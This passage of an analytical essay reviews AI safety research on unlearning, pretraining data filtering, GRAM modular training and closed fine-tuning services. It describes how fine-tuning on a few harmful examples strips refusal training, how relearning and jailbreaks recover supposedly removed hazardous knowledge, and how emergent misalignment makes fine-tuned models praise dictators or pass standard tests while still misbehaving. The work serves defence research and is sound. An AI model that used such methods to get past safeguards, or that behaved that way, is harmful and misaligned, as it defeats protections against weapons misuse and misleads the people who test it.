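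In one respect, these scores overstate what an attacker would get. The added text restored the model's ability to pick the right answer from four options, but the answers it wrote out itself were often wrong and overconfident.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began by defining removal. Take a question that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the resulting weights should be no different from what they would have been had the true answer been the other one. In symbols,

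I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the correct answer, θ the weights before unlearning, U the unlearning procedure, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they approximated it with an experiment. They collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. Then they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on another 157. Because the retraining facts give no clues to the test facts, a model that had lost the 157 should have stayed near chance on them.

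Deeb and Roger found that retraining brought back most of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. The unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model given the same retraining. This held for three unlearning methods, including RMU, and for three sets of facts, one of them a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In one series of tests they applied RMU so strongly that it ruined the model's other abilities, and retraining still brought back most of the facts.

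The exception was a test on the birthdays of invented people, which the model had first learned through fine-tuning. After unlearning, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%. Researchers often test unlearning on invented facts they have just taught a model. Such tests probably make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from the original training, which is the kind that matters for weapons.

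The retraining test can prove that knowledge remains in a model but not that it has been removed, because each fact might be hidden in a separate way, and retraining on some would then not reveal the others. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it does not cover skills such as writing code.

### Attempts at lasting removal

Both studies changed what researchers expect of an unlearning method. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, still describes the experiments by Łucki and colleagues as the most comprehensive adversarial test of these methods. Others have used the tests on different problems. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses them to check whether a model that has stopped producing toxic text can be made to produce it again.

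Some newer work tries to explain why knowledge comes back so easily. According to the survey, ordinary NPO leaves a model in a state where a small change to the weights is enough to undo the unlearning. In one remedy, which resembles TAR's rehearsals, the developer repeatedly looks during unlearning for the small weight change that would best restore the knowledge, and trains the model to withstand it.

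*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers another explanation for why removed knowledge returns. A model's internal activity has a few dominant patterns and many minor ones. Most unlearning methods separate hazardous from harmless text along the dominant patterns, where further training easily reverses the changes. The paper's method also uses the minor patterns, where changes mostly survive an attack. After relearning, models treated with this method had markedly lower scores on hazardous cybersecurity, and they kept their general ability.

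*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests a third approach, which adds hardening to NPO unlearning, again on Zephyr. After ordinary NPO, the model scored 26% on hazardous biology, and fine-tuning on 60 hazardous examples raised this to 63%, about its score before unlearning. With hardening, it reached only 36% after the same attack.

This is real progress against small attacks. But 60 examples is very few, Zephyr is a 2023 model with 7 billion weights, and the figures come from the method's own designers. RMU and TAR both looked stronger in their designers' tests than in other people's. Some work still uses easier measures. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, reports a method that beats RMU on WMDP, but it judges forgetting by how many WMDP questions the model gets right, and RMU had already come close to chance on that measure in 2024.

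Casper and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. That is why some researchers try to keep dangerous material out of the training data.

### Hidden knowledge behind a closed service

Li and colleagues' plan for closed models depends on RMU removing the knowledge. If RMU only hides it, a user might reach it with a jailbreak, without needing the weights.

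There is some evidence that users can recover removed knowledge through prompts alone. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which handwritten jailbreaks extracted hazardous information from an RMU model, although the model resisted many automated ones. Łucki and colleagues mention that Doshi and Stickland recovered a moderate amount of knowledge with prompts. Łucki and colleagues also recovered knowledge by adding text to prompts, but this is weaker evidence because they used the model's internal workings to find the text. A customer of a closed service couldn't repeat that search, though anyone could type in the text once somebody had found it.

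A relearning test is therefore informative even for a developer whose customers will never fine-tune anything. Nobody can try every possible jailbreak, but if fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples brings the knowledge back, it is still in the model and a jailbreak might reach it. However, a model could also keep knowledge in its weights that no prompt can reach. Deeb and Roger accept this, and call removal a stronger property than safety strictly requires.

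A critic can reply that closed developers can also use filters and monitoring around the model to stop jailbreaks. A filter works whether the knowledge in the model is hidden, removed or fully intact. Łucki and colleagues note that a method which corrupts hazardous prompts before they reach the model outperformed RMU at the time, but they did not test it because it does not change the weights.

According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, methods that change a model's weights risk damaging its general ability, while methods that act only at runtime preserve that ability but may leave the knowledge in place. A closed developer can accept runtime methods because users have to go through its service.

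The reply shows that a closed developer needs robust removal less, but removal could still be useful to such a developer. A filter has to recognise a hazardous request however it is disguised, and a model without the knowledge would be safe even when the filter missed one. Li and colleagues describe unlearning as one part of a larger set of measures.

### Two results of the counterfactual test

Unlearning would be needed in all three closed worlds, because people would still ask companies to delete their data and users would still try to jailbreak hosted models. Its benefit for closed services therefore falls outside M and counts in full. That benefit is modest so far, because the best-known method mostly hides knowledge and closed developers also have filters.

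The counterfactual test gives a different result for robustness against fine-tuning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* cites the growing number of open-weight releases as motivation, since anyone who downloads such a model can reverse the unlearning with a little training. As with TAR, developers who release weights need this robustness whatever their competitors do. If nobody near the frontier released weights, the remaining risks would come from thieves and customers of fine-tuning services. A company can repeat the unlearning after a customer's fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues proposed, so it matters less whether the first round survives. If the weights also couldn't be stolen, few would need the robustness.

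Whether an unlearning method is also useful to a closed developer depends on how it achieves robustness. Removing knowledge from the weights also protects against jailbreaks, while slowing down relearning only helps if outsiders can train the model. The two can look alike in a test that counts how many training steps an attacker needs, which is one reason Deeb and Roger designed a different test. They tried it on RepNoise, a defence that Qi and colleagues later re-tested alongside TAR. After a wide search over training settings, they recovered as much knowledge from the defended model as from the original, so RepNoise had slowed attackers down without removing the knowledge.

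Some newer methods may do better. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that training a model to withstand small changes to its weights also makes it more resistant to jailbreaks. If outside tests confirm this, closed developers would benefit from the research too, even though open-weight models prompted much of it.

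## Keeping dangerous knowledge out during training: Deep Ignorance and GRAM

If a developer can't reliably remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, it can try not to teach it in the first place. Deep Ignorance takes this approach to make open-weight models safer, and closed developers can use its results too. GRAM is meant to let a company offer its customers different versions of one closed model, but its method may also help with open release.

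### Filtering the training text

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict ordinary text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing dangerous biology from the pretraining text keeps a model ignorant of it. Most of them worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains public models for research, or at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

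Running a good classifier on hundreds of millions of documents would take a lot of computing, so Deep Ignorance filtered its training data in two stages. First, Llama 3.3, a Meta model, listed key terms from the 24,453 biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected for their unlearning work, and a word search looked for those terms in every document. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the training set without further checks. Second, a small classifier checked the remaining 8% and removed the ones it classified as dangerous. Its training examples included research papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, because dangerous knowledge also appears outside scientific papers. Building and running the whole filter took 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

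The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (word fragments) apiece. They trained one model on the unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions. For one strict version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two listed terms. Since the models were otherwise alike, any difference should come from the filter.

Deep Ignorance tested knowledge of hazardous biology with the WMDP questions. A model could score 46% on these just by picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they never showed the model the four options together and measured how likely it found each answer separately. Guessing would score about 25% on both versions.

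| Training text | Hazardous biology, options shown together | Hazardous biology, options scored separately | General ability (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word search only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word search, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

General ability hardly changed, which makes this a much better trade-off than TAR's. The average score over four general tests was 56.1% without a filter, 55.5% with the strict filter and 57.4% with both filtering stages.

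The drop in hazardous knowledge looks less impressive, especially when the model saw the options together. That is partly because the unfiltered model didn't know much. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it reached 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, and they acknowledge their models are weaker than other open models of the same size. A stronger model would have had more hazardous knowledge to lose, and might also have been better at working out answers from the biology that the filter let through.

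### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps (about 305 million tokens). They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity on harmful text much as RMU does. They left out TAR because it took a lot of compute and was delicate. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models with safeguards added after pretraining.

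The contrast was similar when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not rise. This fits the RMU results, since training on unrelated text can uncover hidden knowledge but can't supply what a model never learned.

Attackers who have the right text can still fine-tune a model on it cheaply. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a single fine-tuning attack as long as the longest in *Deep Ignorance* costs less than $100. Casper, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, called it a proof of concept in his talk on open-weight models.

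O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They put more hope in the difficulty of finding suitable text. The WMDP material was expensive to put together, and text on how to make an actual weapon should be harder to collect than the harmless stand-ins used in the experiments. They also say nobody has worked out how an attacker's effort in collecting text relates to the attack's success.

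In some fields, the data left out of training is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as other language models learn from sentences. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, but somebody might also use them to help design a dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and some have removed viral data from the training set as a precaution, but the missing sequences are available in public databases.

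Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. In the two largest models, filtering also significantly reduced the ability to predict the effects of mutations in viruses, although most of that loss came from one family, the retroviruses. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost $47 to $79 in computing time on H100 chips, a common type of AI processor.

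Their measurements also help to estimate k, the number that describes how quickly the cost of breaking a safeguard grows with a model's size. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* offers only a guess that k is below 1. Maiwald and colleagues report that recovery took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (units of 10¹⁸ calculations) at 150 million weights, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. In the essay's formula, these figures give a k of roughly 1.5 to 1.9 between the two smaller sizes and 0.7 to 1.2 between the two larger ones. The safeguard in the essay's example stays expensive to break at a k of 1.07 if only hardware improves, but needs a k of 1.8 if algorithms improve too. The range for the larger models includes the first value but is well below the second. Protein models may be a poor guide to language models, so this is only a hint, but it is slightly more favourable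 to defenders than the essay's guess.

### Dangerous text in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of hazardous biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. With the summary, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely stopped it from using the summary, so the two defences complement each other. But when the researchers also fine-tuned the models on hazardous text, none of the combinations worked.

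They point out that this weakness may not matter much where the information is easy to find, since a person who can give a model the right paper can also read it. That argument is more reassuring for a model that only looks up answers than for one that can combine fifty papers into a plan its user couldn't have made alone.

Filtering also has little effect on behaviour, as opposed to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, which had been pretrained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They explain that being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from almost any text, while few documents contain the details of virology. Filtering therefore has a narrower use than refusal training. Casper and colleagues also cite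 research in which removing a very specific scientific topic did not produce a durable safeguard, so filtering may not work for all knowledge either.

Deep Ignorance also tried teaching the model false biology. The team had a Claude model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, then mixed the altered papers into the training text. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess.

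### Why filtering did less for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the pretraining text of its open-weight model gpt-oss, removing "certain harmful data" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). According to Wallace, Watkins and colleagues in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company reused filters built for GPT-4o and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets.

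To see whether halving the biology text in gpt-oss's training data had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology text had not been halved. They first trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. The two performed about equally well on biology, and the researchers concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect. On the positive side, they thought attackers might not gain much from training gpt-oss on more biology text either.

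Much of the difference from *Deep Ignorance* may come from how much data was removed. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the whole subject, and their strict filter discarded every document with two suspicious terms. A model trained on half of a large biology dataset still sees a lot of biology. We also can't learn much about the GPT-4o filters from the comparison, because the halving is the only difference Wallace and colleagues report in how the two models were treated.

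The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini is also less controlled, because they are separate products that may differ in many ways, whereas O'Brien and colleagues compared models that differed only in their filters. OpenAI's main biology tests also include tasks such as finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, which probably depend more on reasoning and general laboratory knowledge than on recalling facts about dangerous viruses.

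Casper and colleagues suggest from the two results that filtering works, but that its success depends on how developers do it. O'Brien and Casper both co-wrote that survey, so they have a stake in this reading. Casper and colleagues also note that developers seldom publish how much text they removed or how much computing they used to do it, and without those figures nobody can settle the question. A developer may also discover that a filter failed only at the end of a long training run, and then have to start again.

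### Teaching a subject to a removable part

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of gaps in its knowledge. A company that wants to offer an ordinary version to the public and a version with advanced virology knowledge to vetted laboratories would have to train two models, which is prohibitively expensive for frontier models.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), for getting both from a single training run. The team, mostly from the software company AE Studio, collaborated with Anthropic on the research.

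In ordinary pretraining, a model predicts the next word of a text, and the training program calculates a gradient for each weight, which is the change that would improve the prediction. Every weight then changes a little, so knowledge of any subject ends up scattered across the model. Gradient routing, a technique from 2024, lets the developer choose which weights each text can change, so the knowledge collects in a chosen part of the model.

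GRAM applies this to a transformer, the standard design for language models, in which text passes through a stack of layers. The developer adds a few small groups of neurons to every layer, one group for each sensitive subject. Each of these groups is a module, and the rest of the model is the core. Training then works as follows:

1. The developer labels each batch of training text as general or as belonging to one of the sensitive subjects.
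2. On general text, the core makes the predictions and learns from its errors. Now and then a randomly chosen module joins in, so that the core learns to work with or without modules.
3. On virology text, the core and the virology module predict together. The virology module always learns from the errors, but the core learns from them only some of the time.
4. After training, the developer can delete the virology module or switch it off, and most of the virology goes with it.

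Letting the core learn from only some of the sensitive text is a compromise. In experiments on children's stories, a core that never learned from the sensitive topics became worse at general text, while one that always did absorbed much of the knowledge that the developer wanted to keep separate. In their more realistic experiments, Roland and colleagues let the core learn from half of the sensitive batches.

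In each layer, the output is

output = core(x) + m₁·module₁(x) + m₂·module₂(x) + m₃·module₃(x) + m₄·module₄(x),

where x is what enters the layer and each m is a switch, set to 1 for on or 0 for off. The realistic experiments used four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. A company might set the switches like this for some invented customers:

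| Customer | Virology | Cybersecurity | Nuclear physics | Specialised code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vaccine laboratory | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security firm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reactor designer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the vaccine laboratory, each layer adds up the core and the virology module and ignores the other three modules. Each of the four modules can be on or off, which gives 16 versions of the model. With filtering, the company would need 16 training runs to produce them.

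GRAM's predecessor, SGTM (selective gradient masking), also confined knowledge of a subject to a removable part of the weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., December 2025) reported that an attacker needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to undo SGTM as to undo RMU. This is an improvement, though RMU is easy to undo.

### Comparing GRAM with separately filtered models

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with models that had never seen the sensitive text. They scored each model by its compute ratio, which is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same prediction error, where the ordinary model is trained on everything. If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and reached the scored model's error by step 6,000, the scored model's compute ratio is 0.6. A ratio of 1 means that the scored model predicts as well as the fully trained ordinary model.

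The researchers started with a small model of 26 million weights and two million children's stories sorted into 48 topics. They made four of the topics removable, including alien encounters. The table shows the average scores. The last two columns should be low because they measure how much knowledge remains in the model about topics it should lack.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
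|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering in every column, with a fifth of the training compute. Fine-tuning almost completely reversed unlearning, as in the experiments on RMU. Even filtered models score fairly high on removed topics because a story about aliens is mostly ordinary English.

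The next model had 800 million weights and was trained on web pages, code and scientific papers, with the four sensitive subjects making up about 1% of the text. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, as did a simpler method of training one filtered model and then adding a small set of extra weights for each subject by fine-tuning. GRAM did better than the simpler method when several subjects were switched on together.

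GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training text. Filtering had to treat the unlabelled half as harmless, so the model learned the sensitive subjects anyway and scored 0.85 on them, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. They think this is because a module that has specialised in virology also picks up most of the virology in unlabelled text. This could be a big advantage in practice, because nobody can label trillions of words correctly. But they removed the labels at random, while a real classifier makes its mistakes on particular kinds of text, and they don't know whether the advantage would hold for such errors.

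### What happens in larger models

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, using more training text for larger models. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size. Larger GRAM models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, and they recovered less when fine-tuned.

The result on recovery needs some care because the simulated attacker always had the same small amount of text, about half a million tokens per subject. This was roughly a fifth of an ordinary model's pretraining text on the subject at the smallest model size, but only about 0.2% at the largest. Roland and colleagues note that a fixed attack should achieve less against a larger model. *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as much text in its attacks, and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with far more data to regain at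 least some of the removed knowledge.

Roland and colleagues also caution in their blog post that the scores compare each model with an ordinary model of its own size. In absolute terms, the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A government worried about what an attacker can do with a model would care about its absolute performance.

The GRAM researchers also note that some dangerous knowledge may be so entangled with useful knowledge that no method can separate them. They measured how well the models predict text, not how well the models perform tasks. They don't know how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which might weaken or strengthen the separation. Using GRAM would also complicate a company's training process. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results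 preliminary and says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

### From access control to open release

Like Li and colleagues' plan for unlearning, GRAM controls access only if the developer runs the model, because anyone could turn on the modules in published weights. If the developer deleted the modules before publishing, the model would have the same fixed gaps for everyone, like a filtered model.

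A developer might still prefer GRAM to filtering because one training run would give it a full model to keep and a stripped model to publish. Roland and colleagues mention this use in one sentence of their discussion. Dario Amodei cited GRAM as promising for open weights in a post on July 27, 2026, less than three weeks after its announcement.

There is little evidence for that use. The stripped model would probably be about as hard to tamper with as a filtered model. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtered models are much harder to tamper with than models with other safeguards, but that someone with the right text could still do it for under $100. GRAM's relearning tests used too little text to show whether the stripped model would resist tampering even that well. A company would also have to be confident that the modules held the dangerous knowledge before publishing the core, because it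 could not withdraw the core later.

### Models that go on learning

Filtering and GRAM both leave gaps in a model's knowledge at the end of training. Today's models mostly keep the same weights after that, but researchers expect future ones to learn continually as people use them. In a LessWrong discussion, someone asked whether GRAM would still be useful if a model could learn or work out the missing knowledge.

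The reply there is that leaving out dangerous knowledge would help protect closed models too. To get dangerous virology out of a model that lacks the subject, a user would first have to give it a huge amount of virology. The developer could notice this and step in before the model produced any instructions. The user would also need more computing than if the model already knew the answer.

This is a good defence of GRAM for closed models, but the main part of the argument fails for open ones, because nobody monitors what people feed to a model on their own computers. The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* showed that filtered models use dangerous text from a prompt, and a model that updated its own weights from what it read would in effect be fine-tuned for the attacker during normal use.

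A model might also work out the filtered knowledge for itself, which is a separate problem from being given it. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text that a filter has let through, and they cite experiments in which models inferred facts from scattered pieces of their training data. The better models become at this, the less protection filtering gives. A closed developer could still rely on its other safeguards, but a developer that had published the weights because of the filtering would have nothing to fall back on.

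### Would anyone need this if the weights stayed closed?

O'Brien and colleagues say their work on *Deep Ignorance* was meant to support methods for managing the risks of open-weight models, and their main result is about resistance to fine-tuning. But developers of closed models filter training text too. Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed, describes earlier research in which it removed information about weapons of mass destruction from pretraining text. Like unlearning, filtering can protect a closed model when a jailbreak gets past its other safeguards, so it is useful in all three closed worlds, including the one where weights never leave their developers.

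The fine-tuning attacks are also useful there because, like the relearning tests on unlearned models, they help show whether a model contains knowledge that a jailbreak could draw out. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed developer could use such results when arguing that its model cannot cause a particular harm.

As with TAR and unlearning, closed developers have less need for resistance to fine-tuning. Filtering also makes a closed developer's model less useful to the virologists who pay for it. To avoid this, O'Brien and colleagues propose that the company keep dangerous knowledge in a separate database and let the model read it only when serving trusted users. The proposal relies on the model's ability to use text in its prompt, which is a weakness in an open model.

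By the first section's accounting, then, part of the benefit of filtering falls outside M and counts in full. The part inside M, the reduction in harm from published models, may be larger than TAR's because filtering reduces general ability so little. Its size depends mainly on whether attackers struggle to find the right text.

GRAM passes the test even more clearly, because giving customers different versions of a model makes sense only if the developer controls access to it. Roland and colleagues had a reason to develop it whether or not anyone published weights. If it later makes open releases safer, that saving belongs in M, but it will have come from research on closed models, which is the reverse of what the objection describes.

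Neither project is a strong argument for releasing frontier models. Both teams trained their own models from scratch, the largest with fewer than 7 billion weights. O'Brien and colleagues used an open model, Llama 3.3, to draw up their list of terms, but they used Claude through Anthropic's service to write their test questions, and a closed model could probably have written the list too.

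## Fine-tuning a closed model through its developer's service

The objection assumes that outsiders can tamper with a model only if they have its weights, but fine-tuning services let them train a closed model. If that training can remove safeguards, research on preventing this addresses a risk that exists without open release.

### What the customer gets and what the developer keeps

*Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, describes the few steps a customer takes to train a model. The customer writes a file of example prompts, each with the reply the model should give, uploads it, and picks a model to train. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. Training may take minutes or hours. The customer then receives a name for the new model and can send it requests. Companies use this service to get a consistent style or better results on a narrow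 task, such as sorting documents.

The customer can adjust a few settings, such as the number of passes through the training examples, but never handles the weights. Microsoft, which also sells fine-tuning through its cloud business, tells customers of one of its services that they can't download a fine-tuned model and that nobody else can use it.

Because the developer runs the training, it can inspect the data beforehand. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic screen of the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the screen finds too much of any of these, the job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which category caused the failure. Microsoft also tests the finished model before the customer can use it, checking its replies in simulated conversations for the same kinds of content. It blocks a model that gives harmful replies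 too often, and customers can't change the thresholds. OpenAI runs a similar test on its own service, with 13 categories that include advice on illegal acts, and blocks a model that fails too many examples in any one category.

The developer also sees what customers do with the model afterwards. According to Casper and colleagues, this control lets the developer check customers' identities, monitor for misuse and enforce usage rules, among other things.

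### The 2023 experiments

Soon after OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether its safeguards survived fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the closed model through OpenAI's service, and directly fine-tuned Llama-2, an open-weight Meta model with 7 billion weights. They used 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests as training data, each paired with an answer that complied.

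They then sent each model 330 other harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows how often a reply got a 5, the most harmful score.

| Model | Before | After 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights (open) | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

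Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples undid most of its refusal training and cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on ten examples took five training steps. The closed model ended up at least as compliant with harmful requests as the open one, so keeping its weights private did not by itself protect it.

OpenAI already screened customers' training data at the time, but its screen did not stop Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful examples. They also ran the examples through three existing moderation tools, which flagged between 4% and 27% of the requests or answers. GPT-4, working from the companies' written policies, flagged all 100, so OpenAI could have screened the data better. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing, so the figures describe the service as it was in 2023.

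Their other main finding was that fine-tuning the models on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, with one pass through each collection, made them less safe. Even a perfect screen for harmful data would not have prevented this.

| Harmless training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

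Fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened safeguards much less than fine-tuning on harmful ones, but customers could cause this effect without doing anything wrong. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful conflicts with training it to refuse. They imagine a company that fine-tunes a model into a tutor for high-school students and assumes the original safeguards still work. A provider can catch the weakened safeguards only by testing the fine-tuned model.

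Later work has found further limits to what screening of training data can catch, as Hossain and colleagues note in their review of attacks.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a stranger side effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, again a closed OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), training of this kind leads a model to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because narrow training produces broad misbehaviour.

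The flawed code alone did not cause the broad misbehaviour, which largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. Training on secure code did not produce the misbehaviour either. The model apparently learned something from the intent that the examples implied.

The effect also appears in open-weight models. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues saw it most clearly in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model from Alibaba. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a more closely matched comparison of two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two Qwen models much larger than the 32B one. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, using OpenAI's service for the closed models and Tinker, a hosted training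 service, for the open ones. They then asked each version eight open-ended questions 30 times. Training on insecure code made all four models less aligned.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that fine-tuning on a small number of correct examples was enough to suppress the misbehaviour, even when those examples came from a different subject than the faulty ones. They cautioned that this applies only to emergent misalignment, and that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds.

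The remedy may also be less complete than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and was then trained on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. It then gave almost no misaligned answers on the usual test, but when the prompt resembled the original coding data, it still gave some on two of the eight questions. The result was similar for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model. A provider that relies on one standard test after training could therefore pass a model that still misbehaves in some settings.

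*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers an explanation. It found a small set of patterns in a model's internal activity, present before any fine-tuning, that correspond to a kind of character the model can take on. When the researchers suppressed these patterns throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the patterns to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. If this holds up elsewhere, a provider could suppress the patterns while fine-tuning a customer's model.

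OpenAI's customers could not have run that experiment, because they can only send data and requests, whereas OpenAI's researchers could examine GPT-4o's internals. The phenomenon was discovered through a closed service, but outsiders need open weights or a developer's cooperation to study how it works.

### Who still offers fine-tuning at the end of 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. On May 7, 2026, it stopped letting organisations start fine-tuning if they had never done it before. In July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027. They can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying models, which it will do on January 14 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure, so there is no basis for calling it a safety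 measure.

In late November 2026, Google Cloud still let customers fine-tune its closed Gemini models with example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, or a scoring rule that the model learns to satisfy. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash for the scoring-rule method. Google's overview of the service does not mention safety checks, though the service may still have them.

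In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) was still expanding its fine-tuning service and let customers train o4-mini, an OpenAI model, from more than 13 regions. OpenAI's timetable covers its own platform, and it is unclear what will happen to OpenAI models that customers fine-tune through Microsoft.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers fine-tuning through its Bedrock service. In June 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's own Nova models, several open-weight Llama models and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* had announced that option in 2024, and AWS listed no newer Claude model.

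Most of the closed models these companies name are older or smaller. That limits both the harm a customer could do with them and how much one can infer about the most capable systems from the existence of these services. The Llama models on Amazon's list are different, since anyone who dislikes Amazon's terms can download them and fine-tune them elsewhere.

### Where the protections come from

Judging by their documentation, the providers' checks draw little on research into open-weight models. Microsoft bases its checks on its general responsible AI standard and existing content filters, and it tests fine-tuned models the same way as the originals. Screening training data, testing the fine-tuned model and monitoring its use all depend on the company running the model. Casper and colleagues leave the monitoring of fine-tuning services out of their survey of open-weight safeguards because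 it has no distinct implications for open models.

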